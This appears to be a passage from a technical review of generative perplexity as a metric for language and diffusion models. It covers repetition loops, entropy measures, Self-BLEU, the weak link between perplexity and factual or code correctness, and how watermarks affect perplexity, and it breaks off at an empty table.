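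A 20-token sentence at 3 nats per token adds 60 nats to a text's total negative log-likelihood when it first appears. If the probability of each token reaches 0.99 when the sentence is repeated, every further copy adds only 0.2 nats. A 1,000-token text made of fifty copies would total about 70 nats, a perplexity of 1.07.

Copying becomes less reliable over long distances. Godey and Artzi gave ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models a random sequence followed by a copy of it. With 1,024 tokens in each half, the model with full access to its context averaged 13.8 nats per token on the copy, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability. GPT-2 Large can evidently still copy at 512 tokens, since it gives Mirror a perplexity of 40.8. Mirror's unigram entropy is 5.20 nats, so a model that couldn't copy would give it a perplexity of at least 181, even with the exact token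 frequencies.

### Text chosen for its high probability

Induction also affects the text that models generate. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, with different rules for choosing each token. They scored the continuations with the same model and counted those that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

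| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, here 16, to find a highly probable full text. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, a wider beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws each token only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%.

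Other models of the period had the same problem. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43% of the short phrases in greedy output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Human text is far from the most probable text under a language model. Holtzman and colleagues found that it has a much lower probability per token than beam-search text. They therefore rejected the explanation that beam search produces repetitive output because it misses better texts with even higher probability. Human writing rarely stays predictable for many tokens in a row before using a less likely, more informative word. Citing the philosopher Paul Grice, they conjectured that this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

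"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" concluded that a good generator's perplexity should be close to that of human text. By that standard, a score well below the human one is a fault, and tables that mark lower perplexity as better are inconsistent with it.

Researchers still disagree about why models loop. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on the trained network, including its induction heads. Xu and colleagues reduced loops without worsening the model's perplexity on human text by continuing to train it on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty when the probability of a repeat didn't fall. A reference model trained this way would probably give loops a worse score, but its scores would not be comparable with years of results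 under GPT-2 Large.

### Short loops and long copies

Unigram entropy detects loops because they use few different tokens. A text that repeats one 20-token sentence has an entropy of at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, far below the human average of 5.43. Even a loop that starts halfway through the text is easy to detect. If the first half has an entropy of 5.0 nats and the second half repeats 20 tokens, the whole text has an entropy of at most 4.7 nats.

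Checking entropy alongside perplexity also catches repetition in real systems. In *Unifusion*, Jiang and colleagues found that giving masked diffusion models more sampling steps sometimes lowered both perplexity and unigram entropy, and filled the text with repeated numbers, templates and pieces of tables. A masked model can't revise a token once it has filled it in, so an early repeat stays in the text and can make further repeats more likely.

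Unigram entropy is much weaker at detecting long copies. Repeating a passage leaves its token shares unchanged, so a text made of two identical 512-token halves has the same entropy as one half. Mirror exploits this and has an entropy of 5.20 nats, the same as ELF-M, a trained model.

### Replacing human pages with copies of one page

To test sameness between texts, Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 human texts of 1,024 tokens each from OpenWebText and replaced more and more of them with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Unigram entropy stayed within 0.001 of 5.437 nats, even when all 3,000 texts were identical. Their own measure, which compares the whole set with other human texts, got sharply worse.

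The perplexity improved because the copied page was easier to predict than the average page. When every text is the same, the set's perplexity is that of the single page, so the page must have had a perplexity of 8.9. The page must also have had almost exactly the average unigram entropy, which suggests that the researchers chose it with care, since most human pages range from 5.2 to 5.7. The experiment shows that neither perplexity nor unigram entropy measures sameness across samples. It doesn't show that sameness always improves perplexity, since copying a page with a perplexity of 25 would have made the score worse. However, a generator optimized to score well would drift towards its easiest texts.

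The same weakness affects any score that rates texts one at a time and averages the ratings, whether the ratings come from perplexity, human readers or a large language model. Franca and Tong point out that a generator gets the best possible average by always writing the single top-rated text.

### Two models that get worse with more steps

To detect sameness, a measure has to compare texts with each other. Self-BLEU does this with BLEU, a score from machine translation based on how many of one text's short phrases also appear in another. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the texts match. Franca and Tong compute BLEU for pairs of generated texts, using phrases of two to four tokens, and average the results:

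| Text (OpenWebText) | Self-BLEU | Unigram entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.050 | 5.48 |
| MDLM | 0.044 | 5.64 |
| ELF-M | 0.077 | 5.20 |
| FMLM | 0.137 | 5.18 |
| CoBit-M | 0.545 | 5.39 |
| Mirror | 0.053 | 5.20 |
| Periodic | 1.000 | 5.93 |

The values depend on the procedure. Human text scored 0.31 when Holtzman and colleagues compared each text with all the others at once, which gives a phrase many more chances to match.

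CoBit-M is a continuous diffusion model that represents tokens as strings of bits. Its texts share about eleven times as much wording with one another as human pages do, yet their unigram entropy is close to the human value. CoBit-M had the best perplexity of the 12 trained models, at 19.3, and it ranked third when Franca and Tong used the language model Nemotron as a judge.

Franca and Tong then varied the number of sampling steps for CoBit-M and for ELF-B, another version of ELF-M. With more steps, the perplexity of both models' texts fell below that of human text, but their energy distance from human text kept growing. Energy distance measures how much two sets of texts differ, here on features such as the names they mention and how their sentences connect. CoBit-M's texts became more like one another, with Self-BLEU rising steeply to 0.545 at 256 steps. Their perplexity at 256 steps was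 still slightly above the human value of 17.1, so it presumably fell below that value at a higher step count.

ELF-B's texts instead became more repetitive internally, and its unigram entropy fell. Kornhardt and colleagues also found low entropy, but their perplexity results differ. They measured an entropy of 5.12 nats for ELF-B at 128 steps and 5.09 at 1,024 steps with a different sampler, compared with 5.40 for human text in the same tokenization. ELF-B's perplexity was 21.9 and 24.0 respectively, compared with 17.0 for human text. Whether ELF-B beats human text on perplexity therefore depends on the sampler settings, while the repetition appears in both studies.

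### Four kinds of entropy

The usual checks fail in different ways because "entropy" can refer to different parts of a generator's output. Franca and Tong distinguish four quantities:

- **Within-sample entropy** is the unigram entropy that papers report.
- **Pooled entropy** counts the tokens of all the texts together.
- **Position-wise entropy** takes the first token of every text and computes the entropy of that collection, does the same for the second token and so on, and averages over positions.
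- **Joint entropy** is the entropy of whole texts, H(G) in the formula for generative perplexity. Dividing it by the length L puts it on the same scale as the other three.

Total correlation is the gap between the last two:

total correlation = L × position-wise entropy − H(G)

It measures how strongly the tokens in a text depend on one another. If the generator draws every token independently, it is zero.

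Four tiny generators show the differences. Each writes texts of two letters and chooses equally among the texts listed.

| Possible texts | Within-sample | Pooled | Position-wise | Joint, per token | Total correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB, BA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| AA, BB | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

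Pooled entropy is the same for all four generators. Within-sample entropy is higher for the generator that only writes "AB" than for the one that writes all four texts. Position-wise entropy distinguishes the single-text generator from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish among the other three.

Periodic is a full-size version of the first row. Its within-sample and pooled entropies are both about 5.93 nats, while its position-wise and joint entropies are 0. Mirror corresponds to the third row, because the second half of each text copies the first. It has the same token probabilities at every position as independent draws from the same list, so its position-wise entropy is the same, but its joint entropy is half as large.

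### The joint entropy is out of reach

The thousand or so texts in a benchmark contain almost no information about joint entropy. A set of 1,024 texts has 523,776 pairs. If a generator chose equally among a million texts, there would be about one matching pair for every two sets. With a billion texts, a match would hardly ever occur, and the set would look the same as one from a generator with unlimited variety.

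Matches between samples can reveal that a generator is limited to about a million texts or fewer, which is an entropy of at most 13.8 nats. An ordinary generator with 3 nats of entropy per token has about 3,000 nats over 1,024 tokens. Franca and Tong cite mathematical results showing that no estimator avoids this problem without assumptions about the text. One such assumption is that each token depends only on the few before it, but an estimate based on it would miss Mirror's copying, which spans 512 tokens.

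The limit applies to estimates from the texts alone. An autoregressive generator also provides the probability of each text it writes, and the average negative log-probability of those texts estimates its entropy. Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Large's full vocabulary and scored the text with the same model. The perplexity was 22.73, which corresponds to an entropy of about 3.1 nats per token. Most diffusion models can't provide these probabilities.

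Position-wise entropy is much easier to estimate because it requires only token counts at each position. The estimate still depends on the number of texts, since 1,024 texts can't yield more than 6.93 nats at any position. Franca and Tong therefore compare it only between sets with the same number of texts.

### Dividing by position-wise entropy

Franca and Tong tested a repair that uses the entropy they can estimate:

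adjusted score = generative perplexity / exp(position-wise entropy)

Periodic has a position-wise entropy of 0, so its score stays at 19.6, while varied generators get much lower scores. The adjustment also works when only some of the samples are identical. Suppose the human pages in Kornhardt and colleagues' experiment have a position-wise entropy of 6 nats. Replacing 10% of them with copies of the single page lowers the perplexity from 14.1 to about 13.5, but it also lowers the position-wise entropy by at least 0.27 nats. The adjusted score therefore gets worse by about a quarter or more.

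Mirror defeats the repair. Written out, the adjusted score is

exp( (KL(G‖R) − total correlation) / L )

so a generator can improve it by making its tokens depend on one another in any way at all. Take independent draws that average 7.4 nats per token under the reference model and have a position-wise entropy of 6 nats. Their adjusted score is exp(7.4 − 6), or about 4. Copying the first half into the second roughly halves the average to 3.7 nats and leaves the position-wise entropy at 6, so the adjusted score becomes exp(3.7 − 6), or 0.10.

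In Franca and Tong's benchmark, Mirror had a better adjusted score than every trained diffusion model. Copying can't be the whole reason, because Mirror's ordinary perplexity is 40.8 and Plaid's is only 20.7. To score better than Plaid after the adjustment, Mirror must have a position-wise entropy at least 0.68 nats higher. The adjusted score also improves when the words at each position vary more, whether or not they make sense.

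Even the Periodic generator would pass if each text started at a random point in its 400-token cycle, although it could then write only 400 different texts. Its unigram entropy would still be about 5.9 nats, but its position-wise entropy would rise from 0 to about 6, and its adjusted score would drop from 19.6 to roughly 0.05. Self-BLEU would still detect the repetition, because the texts would share nearly all their phrases.

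Franca and Tong suggest using the adjusted score only when comparison with older results requires perplexity. Otherwise, they treat position-wise entropy as a separate warning sign to report alongside unigram entropy.

### Can unigram entropy stand in for joint entropy?

Pynadath and colleagues propose frontiers that work only if unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as joint entropy. They defend this assumption by treating unigram entropy as close to position-wise entropy, which is an upper bound on joint entropy per token.

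Unigram and position-wise entropy are close only if every text resembles a random sample from the same mix of tokens. Periodic breaks this condition, with 5.93 nats on one measure and 0 on the other. Without the condition, unigram entropy is not an upper limit on joint entropy either. In the table of tiny generators, the one that writes "AA" or "BB" has a unigram entropy of 0 but a joint entropy of 0.35 nats per token. The one that always writes "AB" has higher unigram entropy but lower joint entropy, so the two measures rank these generators in opposite orders, while the argument depends on the rankings matching.

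Pynadath and colleagues' assumption probably fails for CoBit-M, a trained system, as well as for Periodic, which nobody would submit as a language model. CoBit-M's unigram entropy of 5.39 is within the range they recommend for comparisons, and its perplexity of 19.3 is about a fifth of the 90.8 that Duo had in the same benchmark at a nearby entropy of 5.43. On a frontier plot, CoBit-M would therefore look far closer to the reference model than Duo. But its texts share so much wording that its joint entropy is probably well below what the unigram figure suggests, which would make its KL divergence larger than the plot implies.

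The assumption is more plausible for the models that Pynadath and colleagues compared. In Franca and Tong's benchmark, two of these models, MDLM and Duo, both have a Self-BLEU of 0.044, slightly below the human 0.050, so neither shows any sign of sameness. The benchmark doesn't include the third model, CANDI. These figures come from default sampler settings, but a frontier also includes lower temperatures. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, lowering GPT-2 Large's temperature from 1 to 0.9 raised its Self-BLEU from 0.28 to 0.35, past the human 0.31. A frontier would be more trustworthy with Self-BLEU reported at every temperature.

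## Low perplexity without truth or correctness

A text can be varied and coherent and still be false. A reference model learns from what people write, so it gives a sentence a high probability when the wording is common. Common statements are often true, but a popular mistake can also get a high probability, and a little-known fact can get a low one.

### A popular mistake

Henry Selick directed *The Nightmare Before Christmas*, but many people credit Tim Burton, who produced it. Suppose that after "*The Nightmare Before Christmas* was directed by", a reference model gives "Tim" a probability of 0.6 and "Henry" 0.2, and that either surname is then nearly certain. If the sentence has 12 tokens and the other 11 add 30 nats of surprisal in total, the false sentence has a perplexity of 12.7 and the true one 13.9.

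A generator that always chose the better-known name would gain this advantage each time. If it made 30 such choices in a 1,024-token text, the text's perplexity would be about 3% lower than with the right names.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared language models' wrong answers to factual questions with the correct answers. In about 40% to 70% of cases, the wrong answer named a better-known person or thing than the correct one. In 20% to 40%, the person or thing in the wrong answer appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the correct one did.

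A sentence describing an impossible event can even get lower perplexity than one describing a possible event. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". An explorer could hand out a parking ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" is closely related to "car". Under some conditions, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time.

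*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. The models generally gave the highest probabilities to the key words of both true and false statements, lower probabilities to those of fictional statements, and the lowest to those of unfamiliar synthetic statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) treats perplexity as a measure of plausibility and favours false statements that have low perplexity under the model being tested.

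### True statements that score badly

*CONSENS* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) scored the true sentence "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist" as the answer to a question about the scientist. Under Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, "biochemist" had a perplexity of 4,814 (a probability of about 1 in 4,800) and "computational" had 7,117 (about 1 in 7,100). David Baker is a common name, so it gave the model little basis for predicting either word.

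What comes before the answer changes these figures a great deal:

| Text before the question | "biochemist" | "computational" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,814 | 7,117 |
| A true sentence about his protein research | 264 | 294 |
| A false sentence calling him an English footballer | 234,191 | 61,734 |

A generator that starts with an error is likely to score better if it keeps inventing details that fit the error than if it returns to the truth.

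Recent facts have the same disadvantage. For example, Baker's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry is newer than the training data of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. Exact facts also raise perplexity more than vague ones. If a reference model assigns equal probability to every year of the 19th century for the founding of a company, the year 1847 has a negative log-likelihood of 4.6 nats whether or not it is right. The vaguer phrase "in the 19th century" may well have a lower perplexity.

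### Perplexity on true and false answers

Perplexity carries some information about truth. Researchers often test whether a language model's own perplexity on an answer can reveal hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by the model. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

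Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, ran this test on seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, code and software tool use. For answers by two Llama models, perplexity scored between 0.60 and 0.69. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, averaged about 0.70. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a median of 0.652 for perplexity across 80 model-dataset combinations with 500 answers each.

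Token probabilities do not always indicate whether an answer is correct. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), measures based on token probability and entropy scored between 0.41 and 0.50 for Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B on the HaluEval and TriviaQA benchmarks. Deng and colleagues got about 0.65 from perplexity on the same benchmarks with newer models. Differences in the models or in how the researchers collected the answers may explain the gap.

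Two other studies suggest which errors perplexity scoring misses. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that token log-probability predicted hallucinations better than any count of how often the words appeared in the training data. However, answers whose wording was very common in that data were often hallucinated, which the study attributes to memorised or templated phrases. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) warns that token probabilities can miss hallucinations that a model repeats with confidence.

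One reason for the weak signal may be that falsehoods cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether a page is reliable, but only slightly, because one false mention raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to only about 4%.

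These detection tests are also easier than scoring a benchmark text. The answers are usually short, so a wrong word affects the average more than it would in a text of 1,024 tokens. The models are much larger than GPT-2 Large, which probably has less factual knowledge.

### When probability predicts a correct answer

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether answers with a higher probability under the generating model are more often correct, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on six benchmarks. They found that how well probability indicates correctness depends on what is being compared.

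Across different questions in one benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. The link was strongest for mathematics problems. On a test of following instructions, however, the more probable answers from models without chat training were more often wrong.

Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics one. Probability likely reflects mostly how hard the question is, since easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct. Zenn and Geiping also changed the sampling settings, including the temperature. This nearly always changed the probability of the answers, but higher probability came with lower accuracy about as often as with higher.

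Researchers mainly use generative perplexity to compare systems or settings, and Zenn and Geiping found no reliable link in such comparisons.

### Fluent articles with fewer facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared perplexity with factual accuracy in longer texts. They further trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. For some versions they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any single passage's influence on the model.

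Each version then wrote articles from their titles alone. FactScore split the articles into individual claims, and Llama-3.1-8B checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On 231 science topics, an average of 56.1% of the ordinary model's claims were supported, compared with 53.6% for a privately trained model. Yet the private model often had the lower perplexity on these topics. Ramesh and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and factual accuracy, and some low-perplexity texts got low FactScores.

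On 124 AI topics, most of them newer than GPT-J's original training data, the gap in accuracy was small, at 37.7% against 33.8%, but perplexity favored the less accurate text. The private models repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, as a video game, with claims such as "The game features two types of enemies". That sentence would probably have low perplexity under a reference model, since many articles about games contain something like it.

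### Comparing perplexities to isolate the facts

Perplexity is more useful when researchers compare two scores for the same text. Vankov and colleagues divide an answer's perplexity without a source document by its perplexity with the document. Common phrasing affects both scores, so the ratio mostly reflects how much the answer depends on the document. In one test, ChatGPT answered each question once with a Wikipedia excerpt and once without, and the ratio separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of 0.92. But the ratio measures faithfulness to the document, so an answer that accurately repeats a false document would also score well.

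*Truth in Contrast* (2026) pairs openings such as "The following statement is factually true:" with openings that call the statement false, to extract factual evidence from a model's probabilities. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BrainBench, a neuroscience test that gives a model an original abstract and an altered copy, and counts the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

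Generative perplexity has no such control, because each generator writes a different text and the reference model scores it only once.

### A proof about copying

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, prove that a model can be wrong while its perplexity is close to the best possible value. They use a copying task, in which a model is given a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the string. The proof assumes that:

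- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.
- Its position embeddings, the values that tell it where each token is, are compact, which roughly means that they stay within a fixed range however long the text is. This is true of most methods in current use.
- It always outputs the likeliest token, and no token's probability can fall below some tiny minimum.
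- There is an endless string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

By the theorem, for every sufficiently large N, there is another string of length N that the model fails to copy, although its log-perplexity is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the failed copies approaches 0 as N grows, so their perplexity approaches 1.

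The proof goes like this:

1. Take the first N bits of the string that the model copies correctly, and flip one of them.
2. An earlier result by Pasten and colleagues says that such a model gives nearly the same predictions for two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens. One flipped bit in a long string is a small enough fraction.
3. The model therefore still outputs the original string, which is wrong at the flipped bit.
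4. The penalty for that bit has an upper limit because of the minimum probability. Divided by N, it shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a generated text copies a string of 1,000 bits, and the reference model gives each expected bit a probability of 0.99. The text's perplexity is 1.010 if the copy is correct and 1.015 if one bit is flipped.

Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small transformer trained to copy and with Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the two perplexities moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes favored ending its answer early.

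### Choosing between models by perplexity

The second part of the paper is about choosing the more accurate of two models. It uses a simplified case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions and always has the same confidence in its answer. If a is its accuracy and c its confidence, then

log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

This formula can put models in the wrong order:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
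| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| C | 85% | 0.99 | 2.01 |

The least accurate model, B, has the best perplexity. Model A is less confident than its accuracy warrants, and each of C's mistakes raises its perplexity sharply because C is so confident.

Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and measured the model's perplexity and accuracy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so higher perplexity tended to go with higher accuracy, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the highest perplexities.

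### How far the theorem applies to generated text

Both parts of the paper measure how well a model predicts known correct answers, so the theorem is not directly about generative perplexity. The theorem also assumes that the model always chooses the most likely token, whereas a reference model that only scores a finished text does not choose tokens.

The proof's argument still applies to scoring when a generator writes out the altered string and then copies it. A reference model that satisfies the theorem's conditions will give the wrong bit a higher probability than the right one at the flipped position, so a faulty copy would usually score slightly better than a perfect one. Natural text rarely contains thousands of random bits, but a long document that repeats an account number or a table of figures raises a similar problem.

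The results on model selection are mainly relevant to choosing a reference model. A model with lower validation perplexity isn't necessarily better at identifying correct answers, especially in text unlike its training data.

### Code that has to run

Running tests on computer code can automatically check whether it is correct. Gat and colleagues tested the basic version of their 1.7-billion-parameter flow model on both prose and code. On prose, its perplexity under Llama-3 was 10.3, slightly worse than the 9.7 of the variant trained to continue a given text but far below the autoregressive model's 22.3.

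They tested code on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and MBPP, a similar set. The figures are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training data | Model | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 25 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Flow | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Text | Autoregressive | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Code | Flow | 6.7 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Code | Autoregressive | 14.3 | 27.8 | 17.0 |

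The flow model does better on prose but worse on code, though these results are not directly comparable because the code models had different training data and a different task. Gat and colleagues don't report the generative perplexity of the code, so the flow model may have scored worse on that measure too. The text-trained models can be compared more directly. The one with half the perplexity did not clearly solve more problems, but both solved so few that a real difference would be hard to see.

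Part of the flow model's weakness on code comes from having to predict the program's length. When Gat and colleagues gave it the correct length, it solved 11.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, still below the autoregressive model. Perplexity on prose is unlikely to reveal this problem, since an article can end almost anywhere.

### Fluent flow models that fail at mathematics

Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2026), in *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows*, note that recent flow language models match autoregressive models on generative perplexity, but that text with a high likelihood isn't necessarily correct in mathematics and code. They therefore judged their own model, S-FLM, mainly on tasks with known answers. S-FLM represents each token as a point on a high-dimensional sphere and turns random points into text by rotating them step by step.

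For mathematics, they trained models of about 170 million parameters on 11.8 million synthetic word problems with Python programs as solutions. They then ran one generated program for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also trained models to solve Sudoku puzzles, where every blank has only one right digit. The table gives the percentages solved, with the best version of S-FLM in each column:

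| Model | GSM8K | Hard Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregressive | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| MDLM | 18.0 | 30.2 |
| Duo | 17.2 | 58.4 |
| S-FLM | 18.0 | 45.0 |
| FLM, an earlier flow model | 0.3 | 44.5 |
| CANDI | 0.2 | 16.7 |

FLM and S-FLM are the most informative pair. When Deschenaux and Gulcehre trained S-FLM on OpenWebText, the two models had similar generative frontiers at 1,024 steps. Nothing in those curves suggested that one design would solve 18% of the mathematics problems and the other almost none.

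Most of S-FLM's gains came from changes to training and the network, but one came from sampling alone. By default, S-FLM moves each point towards a weighted average of all possible tokens. Moving towards the most likely token instead raised its GSM8K score from 12.4% to 18.0%. Deschenaux and Gulcehre explain that averaging over incompatible continuations can lead to a point that matches no valid token. This probably does less damage in prose, where many words would fit, than in a program that needs one particular number.

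The autoregressive model did best on GSM8K and worst on Sudoku, so no single fluency score could predict both results. Python programs suit a model that writes left to right, but the first blank in a Sudoku may depend on digits later in the grid.

The GSM8K ranking also depends on the settings. At a temperature of 0.1, MDLM solved 33% of the problems and Duo 36%, while S-FLM stayed at about 18%. Deschenaux and Gulcehre trained each model only once, at a small scale. The gap between autoregressive and diffusion models may shrink with model size, since the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Sahoo and colleagues tuned on school mathematics scored within a few points of each other.

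## Comparing a changed model with its original

In studies of watermarking and activation steering, researchers give the original and changed models the same prompts, score both sets of answers with one reference model, and treat a rise in perplexity as a loss of quality.

Using the same prompts and reference model for both versions makes the comparison fairer. Both versions write about the same subjects at the same length, so a hard topic raises both scores, and the reference model's tokenizer and gaps in knowledge affect both sets of text in much the same way. Sharing prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the average loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, and each version answers 200 prompts. If the two versions answered unrelated prompts, the difference between their mean losses would have a standard error of 0.05 nats, or about 5%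 of perplexity. If they answer the same prompts and their losses on each prompt have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error is half as large.

The changed model and its original write different texts, so a difference in how varied those texts are still affects the score. The baseline is the original model's output, which may have its own faults, so moving away from it is not always damage.

### Why a watermark raises perplexity

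The most common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into two halves before each new token. The generator then adds a bonus to the scores of all tokens in one half, which makes them more likely. Someone with the key can later repeat the splits and check whether the text contains more favoured tokens than chance would explain.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. A bonus of 2 multiplies the favoured token's probability by e², or about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. When the split favours A, A's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.97. When it favours B, A's probability falls to 0.35. The likely token therefore loses more than it gains, and its probability averages 0.66. Perplexity under the original model rises from 1.65 to 2.00.

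In *SIMPLEMARK*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the watermarked text's perplexity under the original model into entropy and KL divergence. They prove that a watermark must change the token probabilities for at least some keys to carry any information. Their watermark limits the divergence at each token. With a limit of 0.05 nats, the divergence can raise perplexity by at most about 5%, but a change in entropy can still raise or lower the score.

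Some watermarks avoid the rise by making the changes cancel out across keys. In the two-token example, one key could raise A's probability to 0.9 and another could lower it to 0.7, which averages to the original 0.8. The average loss is then the same as without the watermark, under any reference model, because the entropy falls by exactly as much as the divergence rises. Perplexity can't detect this kind of change on average, however strong it is for a single key. Kim and colleagues tested BiMark, a watermark of this kind, by sampling the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts. The marked and unmarked distributions differed by 51–65% in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 100% for distributions with no tokens in common.

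### A doubled score

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, tested a strong mark with a bonus of 6. Llama 2 7B wrote about 7,000 texts of 200 tokens with the mark and about as many without it, and Gemma 4 31B scored them. The median perplexity was 4.22 without the mark and 9.58 with it.

The difference is 0.82 nats per token. The generator always took the token with the highest score after the bonus, so it left the favoured half only when the best token in the other half was more than about 400 times as likely as the best one in the favoured half. The model's first choice falls outside the favoured half about half the time. If those positions account for the whole rise, each adds about 1.6 nats, so the substitute was typically about a fifth as likely as the first choice.

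Janas and colleagues call the rise expected and report perplexity "only because it is customary" in watermarking papers. Their other checks found no comparable damage. The marked texts used more varied words and repeated fewer three-word phrases. In a separate test with Mistral 7B Instruct, an LLM judge compared pairs of product reviews and social media posts and chose the one that seemed more human-written. At 127 tokens, it preferred the marked text in 49.0% of pairs and the unmarked text in 39.7%. This is weak evidence that the mark is harmless, because a difference in decoding could have caused the preference. The unmarked texts were sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.6, while the marked texts always used the top-scoring token.

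### Repetition in the baseline

Repeated text has low perplexity, so loops in the original model's output can distort the baseline. Park, Lee and colleagues (*WEAVEMARK*, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter generator stored at 4-bit precision, which sometimes copied its own earlier text. They report that this lowered the scores of every method they compared, including generation without a watermark. They conclude that the methods can still be meaningfully compared with each other, but that the absolute scores need caution.

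The first part of that conclusion holds only if the watermark doesn't change how often the model repeats itself. Suppose 10% of the unmarked texts are repetitive loops that average 0.5 nats per token and the rest average 2.5, for an overall average of 2.3. If the watermark turns half of the loops into ordinary text that averages 2.5 nats, the overall average rises to 2.4 and perplexity rises by about 10%, although the text has improved. The lower repetition that Janas and colleagues measured suggests that this can happen in practice.

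A simple safeguard is to report repetition alongside perplexity, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Mark Your LLM*, a study of watermarks trained into a model's weights. Another is to prevent repetition during generation, for example by blocking any four-token sequence from appearing twice.

### Median perplexity with a preference test

Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) used that four-token rule in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, and evaluated the texts by both perplexity and direct comparison. They had Llama-3.2-3B continue the first 30 tokens of web pages for 200 tokens, then took the median perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B. A median can hide a change that ruins a small share of the texts.

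For the second measure, GPT-4o-mini saw a marked and an unmarked continuation of the same opening and chose the better one. It judged every pair twice with the order swapped, and a text won only if it was chosen both times. All other pairs counted as ties. The Net Preference Score is

(wins for marked text − wins for unmarked text) / number of pairs

If marked text wins 20 of 100 pairs, unmarked text wins 30 and the other 50 are ties, the score is −0.10. A judge that always picked the first text would produce only ties, so a score near zero can mean either that the texts are equally good or that the judge can't tell them apart.

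The table lists seven of the 12 watermark settings in the comparison. DEW, shown at two strengths, is the method Schäfer and colleagues propose.

| Watermark | Median perplexity | Net Preference Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
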